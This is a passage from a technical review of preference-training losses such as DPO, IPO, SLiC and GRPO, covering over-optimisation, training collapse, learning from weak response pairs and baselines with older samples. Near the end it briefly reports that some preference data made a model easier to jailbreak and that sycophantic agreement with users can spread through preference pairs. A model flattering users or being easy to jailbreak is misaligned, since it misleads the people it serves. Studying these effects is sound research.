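In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct comparison of the three losses. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each loss. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Their version of SLiC applies the hinge loss to log-ratios and omits the original method's likelihood term.

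DPO, IPO and SLiC all led to over-optimisation. Runs with a small β, which allows a larger KL divergence, often did best after a quarter of an epoch (only about 180 steps at a batch size of 128) and then got worse. Early stopping can therefore work, but developers who evaluate only at the end of each epoch may miss the best version.

DPO and SLiC performed similarly. SLiC's threshold may not have helped because in this version it lies at a margin of 1/β, which is 100 when β = 0.01, and many pairs may never reach it. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation and ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β. It showed little or no decline in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher KL divergences and began to deteriorate almost immediately with all three losses.

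Part of IPO's advantage may come from comparing the losses at equal values of β. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that IPO regularises more strongly than DPO at the same β, so we should expect IPO to have a lower KL divergence. A fairer test would compare their win rates at the same KL divergence. The win rates are too noisy to detect small differences, because each comes from 256 prompts and has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

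Rafailov and colleagues also fitted a curve from earlier work on RLHF to the win rates:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The constants a and b depend on the setting. The curve rises to a peak at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls. This curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d did about as well. The same broad pattern therefore holds for training with and without a separate reward model. For RLHF, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) argues that the peak's location must also depend on the number of comparisons in the data. If this carries over to DPO, IPO and SLiC, the best KL divergence for 92,000 pairs may not be best for a larger or smaller dataset.

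The usual training statistics did not show when a model had passed its peak. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the win rate and either the loss or the share of pairs with a positive margin. Penalising response length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation. DPO and SLiC also over-optimised on Gemma 2 2B with a different dataset of helpful and harmless responses, but that test did not include IPO.

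### Collapse in longer runs

Agarwal and colleagues explain the difference between DPO and IPO through curvature, the rate at which a loss's slope changes. The flatter the loss, the further a model's margins can be from the right ones while its loss stays close to the minimum. Their bound on the distance between the trained model and the ideal one therefore gets worse as curvature falls. IPO's curvature is the same at every margin, while DPO's shrinks exponentially as the margin grows.

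The bound also depends on how well the data cover the ideal model's responses, and it assumes the model can represent the right margins. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less realistic for the squared loss than for DPO's loss, because the squared loss implies that preference probabilities rise linearly with the difference in rewards.

They tested the two losses on Reddit summaries with a T5 model of 770 million parameters, and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the results with the starting model. Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. DPO peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO stayed stable for the rest of the run. The table gives the average margin at the end of training and the loss's curvature there, leaving out the factor β²:

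| Loss | Final average margin | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| IPO, β = 0.5 in Tang and colleagues' notation | 4.7 | 2.0 |

DPO's margin reached 73 even though its update weight shrinks as the margin grows, to about 0.1% of its starting value at that point. The chosen response became less likely under both losses, but its likelihood fell much less with IPO. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the reference model, DPO's loss still collapsed, while IPO's remained stable with slightly lower quality. In this experiment, stability therefore depended on the shape of the loss and not on the reference model.

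This is good evidence that DPO is riskier in long training runs, but it covers one task and three values of β, from 0.1 to 1. DPO did best at 0.1, so raising β within that range did not help. The experiment did not include SLiC.

The results are compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that the losses perform equally well, because that study concentrated on performance near the peak, after a search over β, while Agarwal and colleagues also tracked performance after the peak. Developers who test frequently and keep the best checkpoint may gain little from IPO, but those who train for a fixed number of steps have more reason to use it. Raheja and Pochhi still describe DPO as "overfit-prone" in their 2026 survey and say that IPO's target provides regularisation that DPO lacks.

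### Problems that a different shape cannot fix

As the earlier example with three responses showed, a loss on the margin constrains only the difference between the two log-ratios, so both can rise or fall together. This is still true of IPO, which sets a target only for that difference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this objection to Azar and colleagues' claim that IPO always keeps the model close to its reference. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single best solution, but only if the data cover every response the reference model can give.

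Rafailov and colleagues built a small artificial task to see where training moves probability. In the task, a recurrent network chooses among three actions at each step. They fine-tuned the network on three sequences of actions and then trained it on a single preference pair. With each of DPO, IPO and SLiC, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, training moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, often to just a few of them. The amount varied considerably across repeated DPO runs. One pair is an extreme case, but a real preference dataset also covers only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

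Likelihood displacement can occur with all three losses because they weight the two responses equally, though IPO and SLiC can limit how long it continues.

Tang and colleagues explain why controlling the margin does not fully control the KL divergence. Near the start of training, the smooth losses in effect penalise the average squared margin over the pairs in the dataset. This penalty would have the same gradient as the KL penalty if the pairs came from the current model. With offline data, however, the losses penalise changes only on the collected responses.

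In Tang and colleagues' summarisation runs with IPO, the KL divergence and half the average squared margin rose together while the model stayed close to the reference. The KL divergence went from about 0.3 to 32 as half the average squared margin went from about 0.03 to 3.2, so a small absolute change in the margins came with a much larger one in the KL divergence. With a small β, the model moved further from the reference and the relationship weakened. Tang and colleagues suggest that this could make training unstable, although a suitable learning rate may help.

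Fixing these problems requires changing what the loss measures. One option is to include the likelihood term from the original SLiC-HF loss, which neither Tang and colleagues nor Rafailov and colleagues tested. Another is to replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, reports that the resulting algorithm is provably robust to over-optimisation, unlike standard DPO.

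## What does the rejected response add to training on good responses alone?

Training only on chosen responses teaches a model to reproduce them. This is enough when the chosen responses are good and the model already writes similar ones fairly often. Adding a loss term that lowers the probability of the rejected response helps most when the reference model rarely produces good responses, or when the chosen response is better than the rejected one but no better than what the model can already write. Experiments from 2024 and 2025 support both claims. They provide much less evidence that coupling the update on the rejected response to the update on the chosen one matters.

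### The limit of imitation

Suppose developers sample N responses to a prompt from the reference model, a perfect judge picks a good one whenever there is one, and the model learns to reproduce the picked responses exactly. If a fraction p of the reference model's responses are good, the trained model gives a good response with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Good responses before training | After training on the better of 2 | After training on the best of 10 |
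|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 19% | 65% |
| 50% | 75% | 99.9% |

When responses are compared in pairs, training only on the chosen ones can at most double the share of good responses. This limit hardly matters if half the responses are already good, but if only 1% are, training can raise the share to no more than 2%, so it is nearly useless.

Noisy labels lower the limit further. In the earlier example with three responses, the ideal model gives the best response, A, a probability of 78%. If the Bradley-Terry raters from that example compared random pairs of samples, A would be the chosen response 65% of the time, so chosen-only training would stop at 65%. DPO could reach 78% from the same comparisons because it fits the margins between responses, not how often each was chosen.

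Developers can also get past the limit by sampling again from the improved model. Eight rounds of training on the better of two fresh samples would raise the share of good responses from 1% to 92%, the same as one round of training on the best of 256 samples. Real models generalise between prompts, so the limit is less strict in practice.

### A toy problem with two rewards

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested how the benefit of a push-down term depends on where the good responses are. They began with a bandit problem, in which the model makes one choice and receives a reward for it. Each prompt was a single token from a set of 100, and each response was a sequence of ten tokens from the same set. The model was a transformer with 0.9 million parameters.

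The reference model favoured tokens near token 15. One reward function, R₁, was highest for token 70, and the other, R₂, was highest for token 20. The reference model was about eight times as likely to choose token 20 as token 70, so over ten tokens, the best response under R₂ was about a billion times as likely as the best one under R₁.

Tajwar and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt from the reference model and compared four ways of training on this fixed data:

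- Best-of-N fine-tunes on the response with the highest reward.
- Reward-weighted regression (RWR) fine-tunes on all the responses, with weights that grow exponentially with the reward.
- Best-of-N with a push-down term also lowers the probabilities of the other nine responses.
- IPO trains on pairs of the sampled responses.

IPO achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than best-of-N and RWR when the best responses were unlikely (R₁). When they were likely (R₂), IPO's lead over RWR was smaller. In a simpler version of the experiment with one-token responses, best-of-N beat IPO on R₂, possibly because there were few responses to choose from.

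Adding a push-down term to best-of-N improved it greatly with both rewards. This comparison helps to separate the push-down term from coupling, because the new loss is

−log π(best response) + β × (sum of log π over the other responses)

Each response has a constant weight, so this is a separate loss. Tajwar and colleagues report that it closed the gap to IPO, but later describe it as still behind the coupled losses. The push-down term therefore seems to account for most of IPO's advantage in this task. But the loss has no lower limit and easily became unstable, so the researchers stopped pushing a response down once its probability fell below a threshold. IPO doesn't need this threshold because it has a target margin.

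### Rewarding short responses

The next experiments used language models and a reward that depended only on response length. Tajwar and colleagues compared DPO with offline RWR and with fine-tuning on only the chosen responses, which they call Pref-FT.

| Task | Best response | Position of the best responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | As short as possible | Unlikely under the reference model | DPO clearly better |
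| Mode Length | As close as possible to the average length of 203 | Likely under the reference model | All methods similar |
| Skew Length | As short as possible | Unlikely under the reference model, common in the preference data | DPO clearly better |

For Skew Length, 95% of the responses in the data were cut to short random lengths. Training on only the chosen responses therefore included many short examples, but it still moved the model less than DPO did.

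Mode Length is the clearest evidence that chosen-only training can be enough. The other two tasks favour DPO in a way that ordinary preference data may not, because their reward keeps rising until the response is empty. A method that goes beyond its training examples can therefore only gain reward. By contrast, most real qualities, such as detail or politeness, become faults when exaggerated.

### Real preference data

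Tajwar and colleagues then used two instruction-following datasets. For AlpacaFarm, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters generated pairs of responses, and a reward model labelled them. For UltraFeedback, they trained Mistral-7B on responses from stronger models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. DPO raised the average reward more than chosen-only fine-tuning on both datasets. They plotted these results without giving exact scores, and used only reward models to evaluate the responses.

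They also tracked how the likelihood of each response changed on held-out pairs:

| Dataset and model | Method | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1.4B | Chosen-only | More likely | More likely |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1.4B | DPO | Less likely | Less likely |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | Chosen-only | More likely | More likely |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | DPO | More likely | Less likely |

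Chosen-only training raised the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses, as the equations for one pair predict when the two gradients are similar. The margin between them stayed close to zero, so the model had learned the dataset's style more than it had learned to prefer better responses.

On AlpacaFarm, DPO made the chosen responses less likely but still improved the reward, so this likelihood displacement was harmless. The gain must have come from responses outside the pairs. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the different pattern on UltraFeedback to a larger model and more distinct responses. Both changed at once, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

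The experiments on the bandit problem varied only the number of prompts. With few prompts, IPO made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but with many prompts it made both less likely. A model of fixed size has less room to treat each pair separately as the dataset grows.

### Push-down terms with fresh samples

Sampling new responses during training also helped, and Tajwar and colleagues tested whether this made the push-down term unnecessary. Their online versions of DPO and IPO train on pairs of new responses that a reward model has ranked. The table compares these with offline DPO or IPO, online RWR and PPO. PPO also has a push-down term, because it lowers the probability of responses with below-average rewards.

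| Method | Fresh samples | Push-down term | Bandit reward, R₁ | Response length, Min Length | Response length, Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | No | Yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| Online RWR | Yes | No | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| Online DPO or IPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Lower is better in the last two columns. Online DPO or IPO was best or joint best on every task. Neither online sampling nor a contrastive loss was consistently more important, since online RWR beat offline IPO on the bandit problem but did far worse than offline DPO on Min Length. The lengths are uncertain, with a reported spread of 25.4 for PPO on Min Length and 14.0 for offline DPO on Skew Length.

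Online DPO was also fast, converging on Min Length in 0.4 hours, compared with 1.3 hours for offline DPO, 4.8 for PPO and 15.5 for RWR. Offline DPO converged even faster on Skew Length, in 0.12 hours, but to a worse solution.

### Mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

Tajwar and colleagues explain these results using the two directions of the KL divergence. Let q be the target distribution and p the model's current distribution.

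- The forward KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p), is the average of log(q/p) over responses drawn from the target. It is large if the model neglects any response that the target makes likely. Minimising it is mode-covering, because the model has to cover every peak, or mode, of the target.
- The reverse KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q), averages over the model's own responses, as the KL penalty in RLHF does. It is large if the model often writes responses that the target makes unlikely. Minimising it is mode-seeking, because the model can do well by concentrating on one peak.

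Offline fine-tuning on chosen responses minimises a forward KL divergence whose target is the distribution of those responses. The RLHF objective is mode-seeking because maximising it is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π*), as the derivation of the ideal model showed.

Textbooks usually illustrate the difference with a model that is too simple to match the target. Tajwar and colleagues show that the two objectives also behave differently when the model can match it exactly. If every response has an independent score, one gradient step changes the scores in proportion to

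forward: q − p

reverse: p [log(q/p) + KL(p ‖ q)]

For example, suppose A and B are equally good responses, C is a poor one, and the current model gives C the highest probability. The table shows one training step of size 1.

| Response | Target | Current model | After a forward KL step | After a reverse KL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 30% | 40.8% | 48.5% |
| B | 45% | 10% | 16.6% | 14.2% |
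| C | 10% | 60% | 42.6% | 37.3% |

The forward step raises the score of B most because B is furthest below its target. The reverse step favours A because it multiplies each change by the response's current probability. It also takes more probability away from C, so the model gives a good response 62.7% of the time instead of 57.4%. However, its responses are less varied, with A already above its target. Both methods would eventually reach the same distribution, but developers normally stop training well before that.

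The account fits online reinforcement learning well. Its application to offline DPO and IPO is less secure, because these losses do not minimise the reverse KL divergence. For them, Tajwar and colleagues prove a weaker result, which follows from the earlier equations for one pair. A push-down term with weight w⁻ adds

w⁻(‖g⁻‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩)

to the growth of the margin, where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. This is positive for at least one possible rejected response, because the average of g⁻ over the model's own samples is zero. The proof does not show that a particular dataset contains such a response. To guarantee that the chosen response also gains probability, it needs the inner product to be zero or negative, and many real pairs don't meet that condition.

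Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect is better evidence of mode-seeking in language models, because it moves probability to tokens that are already likely. But the response that the current model makes most likely may be a poor one. Mode-seeking can therefore explain why push-down terms change a model quickly, but it does not guarantee that the change is an improvement.

### Learning from two weak responses

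In the experiments described so far, the chosen response was usually worth imitating. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) studies pairs in which the chosen response is weak and the rejected one is even weaker. It proposes that a model can improve by learning the difference, or delta, between them. Training on the chosen responses alone must fail here if it runs long enough, because the model that best fits the data writes the weak responses.

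In their first test, they removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. They then trained two Llama models on the rest. In another test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills.

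| Model | Training pairs | Before | Fine-tuned on chosen | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Filtered UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Filtered UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Own responses over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

Chosen-only fine-tuning lowered the average, while DPO raised it every time, though only by 0.4 to 1.2 points. The two methods also differ in more than the rejected response, because DPO's reference model limits how far training can move the model and fine-tuning has no such limit. Reversing the pairs is a better control. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer the smaller model's responses, its average fell to 63.2, so the direction of the difference mattered.

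The effect was much larger in an artificial task. Geng and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to include bold section headings in its answers and counted the headings before and after training. The model wrote 5.9 on average before training.

| Training | Bold sections after training |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on responses with 2 | 2.9 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 9 | 24.6 |
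| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to another 3 | 6.1 |

DPO taught the model to write more headings even though both responses in each pair had fewer than it already produced. The model also put almost every word in bold. The pairs favored more headings without setting a limit. Fine-tuning on examples with nine headings also produced more than nine, so models don't always imitate their training examples as closely as the theory assumes.

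### Matching a recipe that used stronger models

Geng and colleagues next applied the idea to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly developed model that had finished supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. The original Tülu 3 recipe had GPT-4o rank responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues instead used responses from two small models and always labelled the larger one's response as chosen. The resulting labels matched GPT-4o's ranking on 80.5% of pairs.

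The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks. Tülu-3-8B-SFT started at 57.2.

| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Various stronger models | 63.0 |

The best small-model pairs matched the original data at a fraction of the cost. The 0.4-point lead means little, because Geng and colleagues chose the best of five runs, as the Tülu developers had done. In a similar test, OLMo-2-7B-SFT scored 55.0 after training on small-model pairs and 54.8 after training on the original preference data.

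The "weak" models were sometimes stronger than Tülu on individual benchmarks, which the average does not show. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 and Tülu scored 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 may be ordinary learning from a better model. The pairs from the two smallest Qwen models give cleaner evidence on GSM8K, because the model that wrote the chosen responses scored 66.2, below Tülu's 76.0. Training on those pairs still raised Tülu to 79.8.

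Fine-tuning Tülu on the chosen responses alone helped only when they came from a stronger model. DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved Tülu more than fine-tuning on responses from the 72-billion-parameter one. But Tülu had already been fine-tuned on strong responses, so further fine-tuning on similar ones may have had little to add.

### Why subtracting two weak signals can help

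Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression. A student model sorts points into two classes, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its weight vector and the correct one. Two teacher models label the same points, one more accurately than the other. Training raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two updates cancel. On average, the student's weights move in the direction

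(better teacher's vector) − (worse teacher's vector)

with both vectors scaled to length 1. The better teacher's vector lies closer to the correct one, so this difference always points partly in the right direction, however poor the teachers are. The rest of it is error, which does little damage at first unless it adds to the student's own mistakes. In a space with many dimensions, random errors rarely line up in that way. Chosen-only training would instead pull the student towards the better teacher, mistakes included.

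In the paper's example, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student. But if all the errors are at right angles to one another, the student's accuracy peaks at only 80.2%, and training for too long reduces it to 57%. If the teachers make the same kind of errors, most of those errors cancel, and the student can reach about 87%. This may be one reason pairs from the same model family work well.

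The proof uses the loss −m, with m in plain log-probabilities. This loss pushes down the rejected response's log-probability without coupling the weights on the two responses. As in the bandit problem, the benefit therefore comes from subtracting the rejected response's gradient.

### Delta learning in Olmo 3

While developing the reasoning version of its Olmo 3 models, the Allen Institute for AI found that further supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B made the model worse. Its researchers then trained with DPO, using the same traces as the preferred responses and making the rejected responses as poor as possible to widen the difference. *Olmo 3* reports that this improved results on a wide range of benchmarks.

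This is a practical test of one part of the hypothesis, that responses can still be useful in pairs after they stop being useful for imitation. It does not test learning from weak models, because Qwen3 32B is far larger than the models that wrote Geng and colleagues' chosen responses.

### When the difference misleads

A higher-quality chosen response does not guarantee that DPO will help. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results generally improved as the difference in quality grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

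Tülu got worse with two pairings, in which the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO was discouraging good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than Tülu's own. Fine-tuning on the 72-billion-parameter model's responses alone improved Tülu, so chosen-only training is the safer choice when both responses are much better than the model's own.

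The difference between two models also includes traits that developers did not intend to teach. Qwen 2.5 3B is more capable than the 1.5B model but easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests. After training on responses from this pair, Tülu's average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 after training on the original Tülu 3 data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how excessive agreement with the user can similarly spread through preference pairs with neutral content. Its experiments include delta-learning data.

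Results with other models have been mixed. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) paired responses from Qwen3-4B with those from Qwen3-0.6B. The average change over seven benchmarks was +1.6% in one setting and −3.0% in another. When the same two models write every pair, the model in training can learn to recognise the writer from superficial features instead of learning what makes a response better. This is harder when several models write the preferred responses and several write the rejected ones.

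## Why does it matter whether the model itself wrote the responses?

When a model trains on responses it has just written, raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one moves the model, on average, in the same direction as raising the chosen one alone. At the start of online training, lowering the rejected response therefore changes only how noisy the updates are. When the responses come from another model, or from an older version of the same model, lowering the rejected response also changes the final model and can make training collapse.

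### Why the average update is the same

Let g(y) be the gradient ∇log π(y|x). Its average over the model's own responses is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one:

average of g(y) = sum of π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = sum of ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

Now sample two responses from the current model and let a judge label one as chosen and the other as rejected. The labels do not change which two responses the model wrote, so g⁺ + g⁻ still averages to zero. The average of g⁻ is therefore minus the average of g⁺, and

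average of (g⁺ − g⁻) = 2 × average of g⁺

At the start of training, every margin is zero, so DPO and IPO give every pair the same weight. Whatever the quality of the labels, their average update then matches that of chosen-only training with a larger learning rate. If the judge labels at random, the average update is zero for all three methods.

Once the margins differ between pairs, so do the weights, and the gradients no longer cancel exactly. For DPO the change is small at first. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 lowers a pair's weight by only 5%. For IPO we can calculate the difference at any margin. IPO's weight is 1/τ − 2m, and the average of m(g⁺ − g⁻) over independent fresh pairs is twice the gradient of the KL divergence. The average update is therefore

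(2/τ) × [average of g⁺ − 2τ ∇KL(π ‖ π₀)]

So online IPO is, on average, chosen-only training with a KL penalty.

The identity fails on offline data because the average of g(y) points in the direction that would make the model imitate whoever wrote the responses. The average of g⁺ − g⁻ is therefore twice the average of g⁺ minus twice this imitation direction. Contrast thus removes the part of the update that teaches the model the general style of the dataset. This fits Tajwar and colleagues' finding that training offline on only the chosen responses made the rejected responses more likely too.

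### Contrast does not always reduce noise

Tang and colleagues describe contrastive losses as variance reduction, which should make the training signal more stable. In a small calculation, not taken from a published experiment, this effect depends on how good the model already is.

Suppose that a prompt has two possible responses, that response 1 always beats response 2, and that the model gives response 1 a probability p. One adjustable score, the log-odds of response 1, controls both probabilities. The gradient of log π with respect to this score is 1 − p for response 1 and −p for response 2. For a pair of fresh samples, the updates are:

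| Sampled pair | Probability | Coupled update, g⁺ − g⁻ | Twice the chosen-only update, 2g⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 twice | p² | 0 | 2(1 − p) |
| One of each | 2p(1 − p) | 1 | 2(1 − p) |
| Response 2 twice | (1 − p)² | 0 | −2p |

Both columns average 2p(1 − p), as the identity requires, but their variances differ:

| p | Mean of both updates | Variance, coupled | Variance, twice chosen-only |
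|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.148 | 0.616 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.148 | 0.040 |

When p is 0.1, most pairs contain two copies of the worse response. Chosen-only training still reinforces that response, and offsets this with a large update whenever response 1 appears. It therefore needs about four times as many pairs as the coupled loss to estimate the average update equally well. When p is 0.9, chosen-only training makes a small, nearly constant update, while the coupled loss produces no update from 82% of the pairs, so chosen-only training needs fewer pairs. The variances of the two methods' updates are equal at p = 0.75.

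The low-p case may help explain why online RWR did much worse than online DPO in Tajwar and colleagues' Min Length task, where the best responses were rare.

### Baselines and GRPO

The same arithmetic appears in reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples a response y with reward r and updates the model in the direction (r − V)g(y), where V is called the baseline. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that, with fresh samples, any V that does not depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged.

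If the chosen response has a reward of 1 and the rejected one 0, a baseline of 0 gives chosen-only training. A baseline of ½ gives ½(g⁺ − g⁻), so the push-down term comes from the baseline. Researchers have long known that a sensible baseline can add noise. *QuantFactor REINFORCE* (2024), a paper on searching for trading signals, credits earlier work with showing that an expected-reward baseline does not always lower the variance. That earlier work also used a two-option example.

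Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) works out the update for K responses, of which m are correct and n are wrong, when GRPO does not clip large updates:

(√(mn)/K) × (average gradient of correct responses − average gradient of wrong responses)

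GRPO's gradient is a positively weighted average of the same pairwise differences that DPO uses. With one correct and one wrong response, it is ½(g⁺ − g⁻), where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. *It Takes Two* (Wu et al., 2025) calls GRPO "secretly DPO" and tests groups of two responses, which other researchers had considered too small. They performed about as well as groups of 16, used one-eighth as many samples and cut training time by over 70%.

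Despite this resemblance, DPO's weight depends on the margin, whereas GRPO's depends on how many responses were correct. Without clipping, two-response GRPO gives every mixed pair (one correct response and one incorrect) the same constant weight, so it is not coupled in the strict sense. GRPO's updates still become smaller on average as the model improves, because fewer groups contain a mistake.

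### Push-down that limits itself

The push-down term acts on a response only when that response appears in the data. In online training, a wrong response whose probability falls from 10% to 0.1% appears one hundredth as often. The average push on a response across all samples is its probability times its gradient, so the push fades as the response becomes rare. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe this as a natural stopping point, because training on mistakes stops once the model no longer makes them.

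An offline dataset repeats the same rejected responses on every pass, however unlikely they have become. In Agarwal and colleagues' long run, DPO's shrinking weight did not stop the margin from growing. An offline dataset also contains the very unlikely rejected responses that tend to cause the strongest squeezing. Tang and colleagues similarly suggest that online training behaves differently because it uses only responses that are likely under the current model.

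This limit applies to each response separately. A model can make the same kind of mistake in thousands of different wordings, and if their combined probability is high, it will keep sampling them. The limit also doesn't prevent the chosen response from losing probability through shared parameters.

Importance sampling can restore the limit when the samples are out of date. It multiplies each update by the response's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. If a rejected response has become 100 times less likely since then, the update pushing it down shrinks to one hundredth of its size. The corrected gradients again average to zero, but the ratios can vary enough to add a lot of noise, so PPO and GRPO clip them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* proposes an asymmetric version of importance sampling that can handle good and bad examples even in fully offline training.

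### Baselines with samples from an older model

Reinforcement learning of language models is rarely fully on-policy. Running generated code or waiting for a human judgement can take minutes or hours, so developers often train on samples from an earlier version of the model. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the baseline affects such training without importance sampling.

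They first analysed a model with an independent score for each response. Let μ be the model that wrote the samples and R its average reward. On average, a training step changes the score of response y in proportion to

μ(y)(r(y) − V) − (R − V)π(y)

For a given response, the first term stays constant during training. When V is below R, the second term limits how likely the response becomes, because it grows as the response's probability rises. If V equals R, this effect disappears, and the response with the largest first term eventually gets all the probability. If V is above R, the second term instead pushes the response's probability up, and the result can depend on where training started.

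For example, suppose that response A has a reward of 0.6, B has 1 and C has 0. The older model's average reward is 0.4, and its formula gives these end points:

| Baseline | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, before training | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.40 |
| V = 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.70 |
| V = 0.3 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.64 |
| V = 0.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 |

B is the best response, but A appears five times as often in the samples, so it gets the larger total push. With a baseline of V = 0.4, B disappears and the model cannot rediscover it by sampling again. Further rounds of fresh samples would raise B's share if V were 0. On-policy REINFORCE would favour B in the long run with any baseline.

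The critical baseline also applies to preference pairs. If the winning response gets a reward of 1 and the losing response gets 0, the average reward is always ½, and using ½ as the baseline gives an update proportional to g⁺ − g⁻. Training on offline data with the loss −m is therefore equivalent to using exactly the critical baseline, where nothing stops the margin from growing. IPO avoids this because its weight reaches zero at a finite margin.

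Arnal and colleagues tested the theory on a problem with 100 options, where the sampling model's average reward was about 0.54. The trained model kept many options when the baseline was below this average and only one when it was at or above it. They then repeated the procedure for 40 rounds, using the model trained in each round to generate samples for the next. When the baseline was at or above the average, later rounds never recovered from the poor choice made in the first.

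Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were trained on MATH problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each prompt had eight samples, and the model that generated them was refreshed only every 250 steps. All seven Llama runs collapsed when the baseline was the average reward of a prompt's eight samples. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training stable in the seven comparison runs. On a prompt that the model solves half the time, this changes the weights on correct and wrong answers from +1 and −1 to +1.1 and −0.9.

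The shift adds 0.1 × g(y) for every sampled response, right or wrong. This term averages to zero when the current model wrote the responses, but when an earlier version wrote them, it fine-tunes the model slightly towards that version. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret the method this way. The method's success is therefore as much evidence for staying close to the model that wrote the responses as for ignoring mistakes. If every response to a prompt is wrong, the shift makes those responses slightly more likely.

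Arnal and colleagues found that their method learned faster than GRPO and reached higher accuracy, but they call for more testing. In an outside comparison in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), the method averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4% for GRPO. GRPO scored higher on three of them, including both sets of problems from the AIME, a competition for strong school students.

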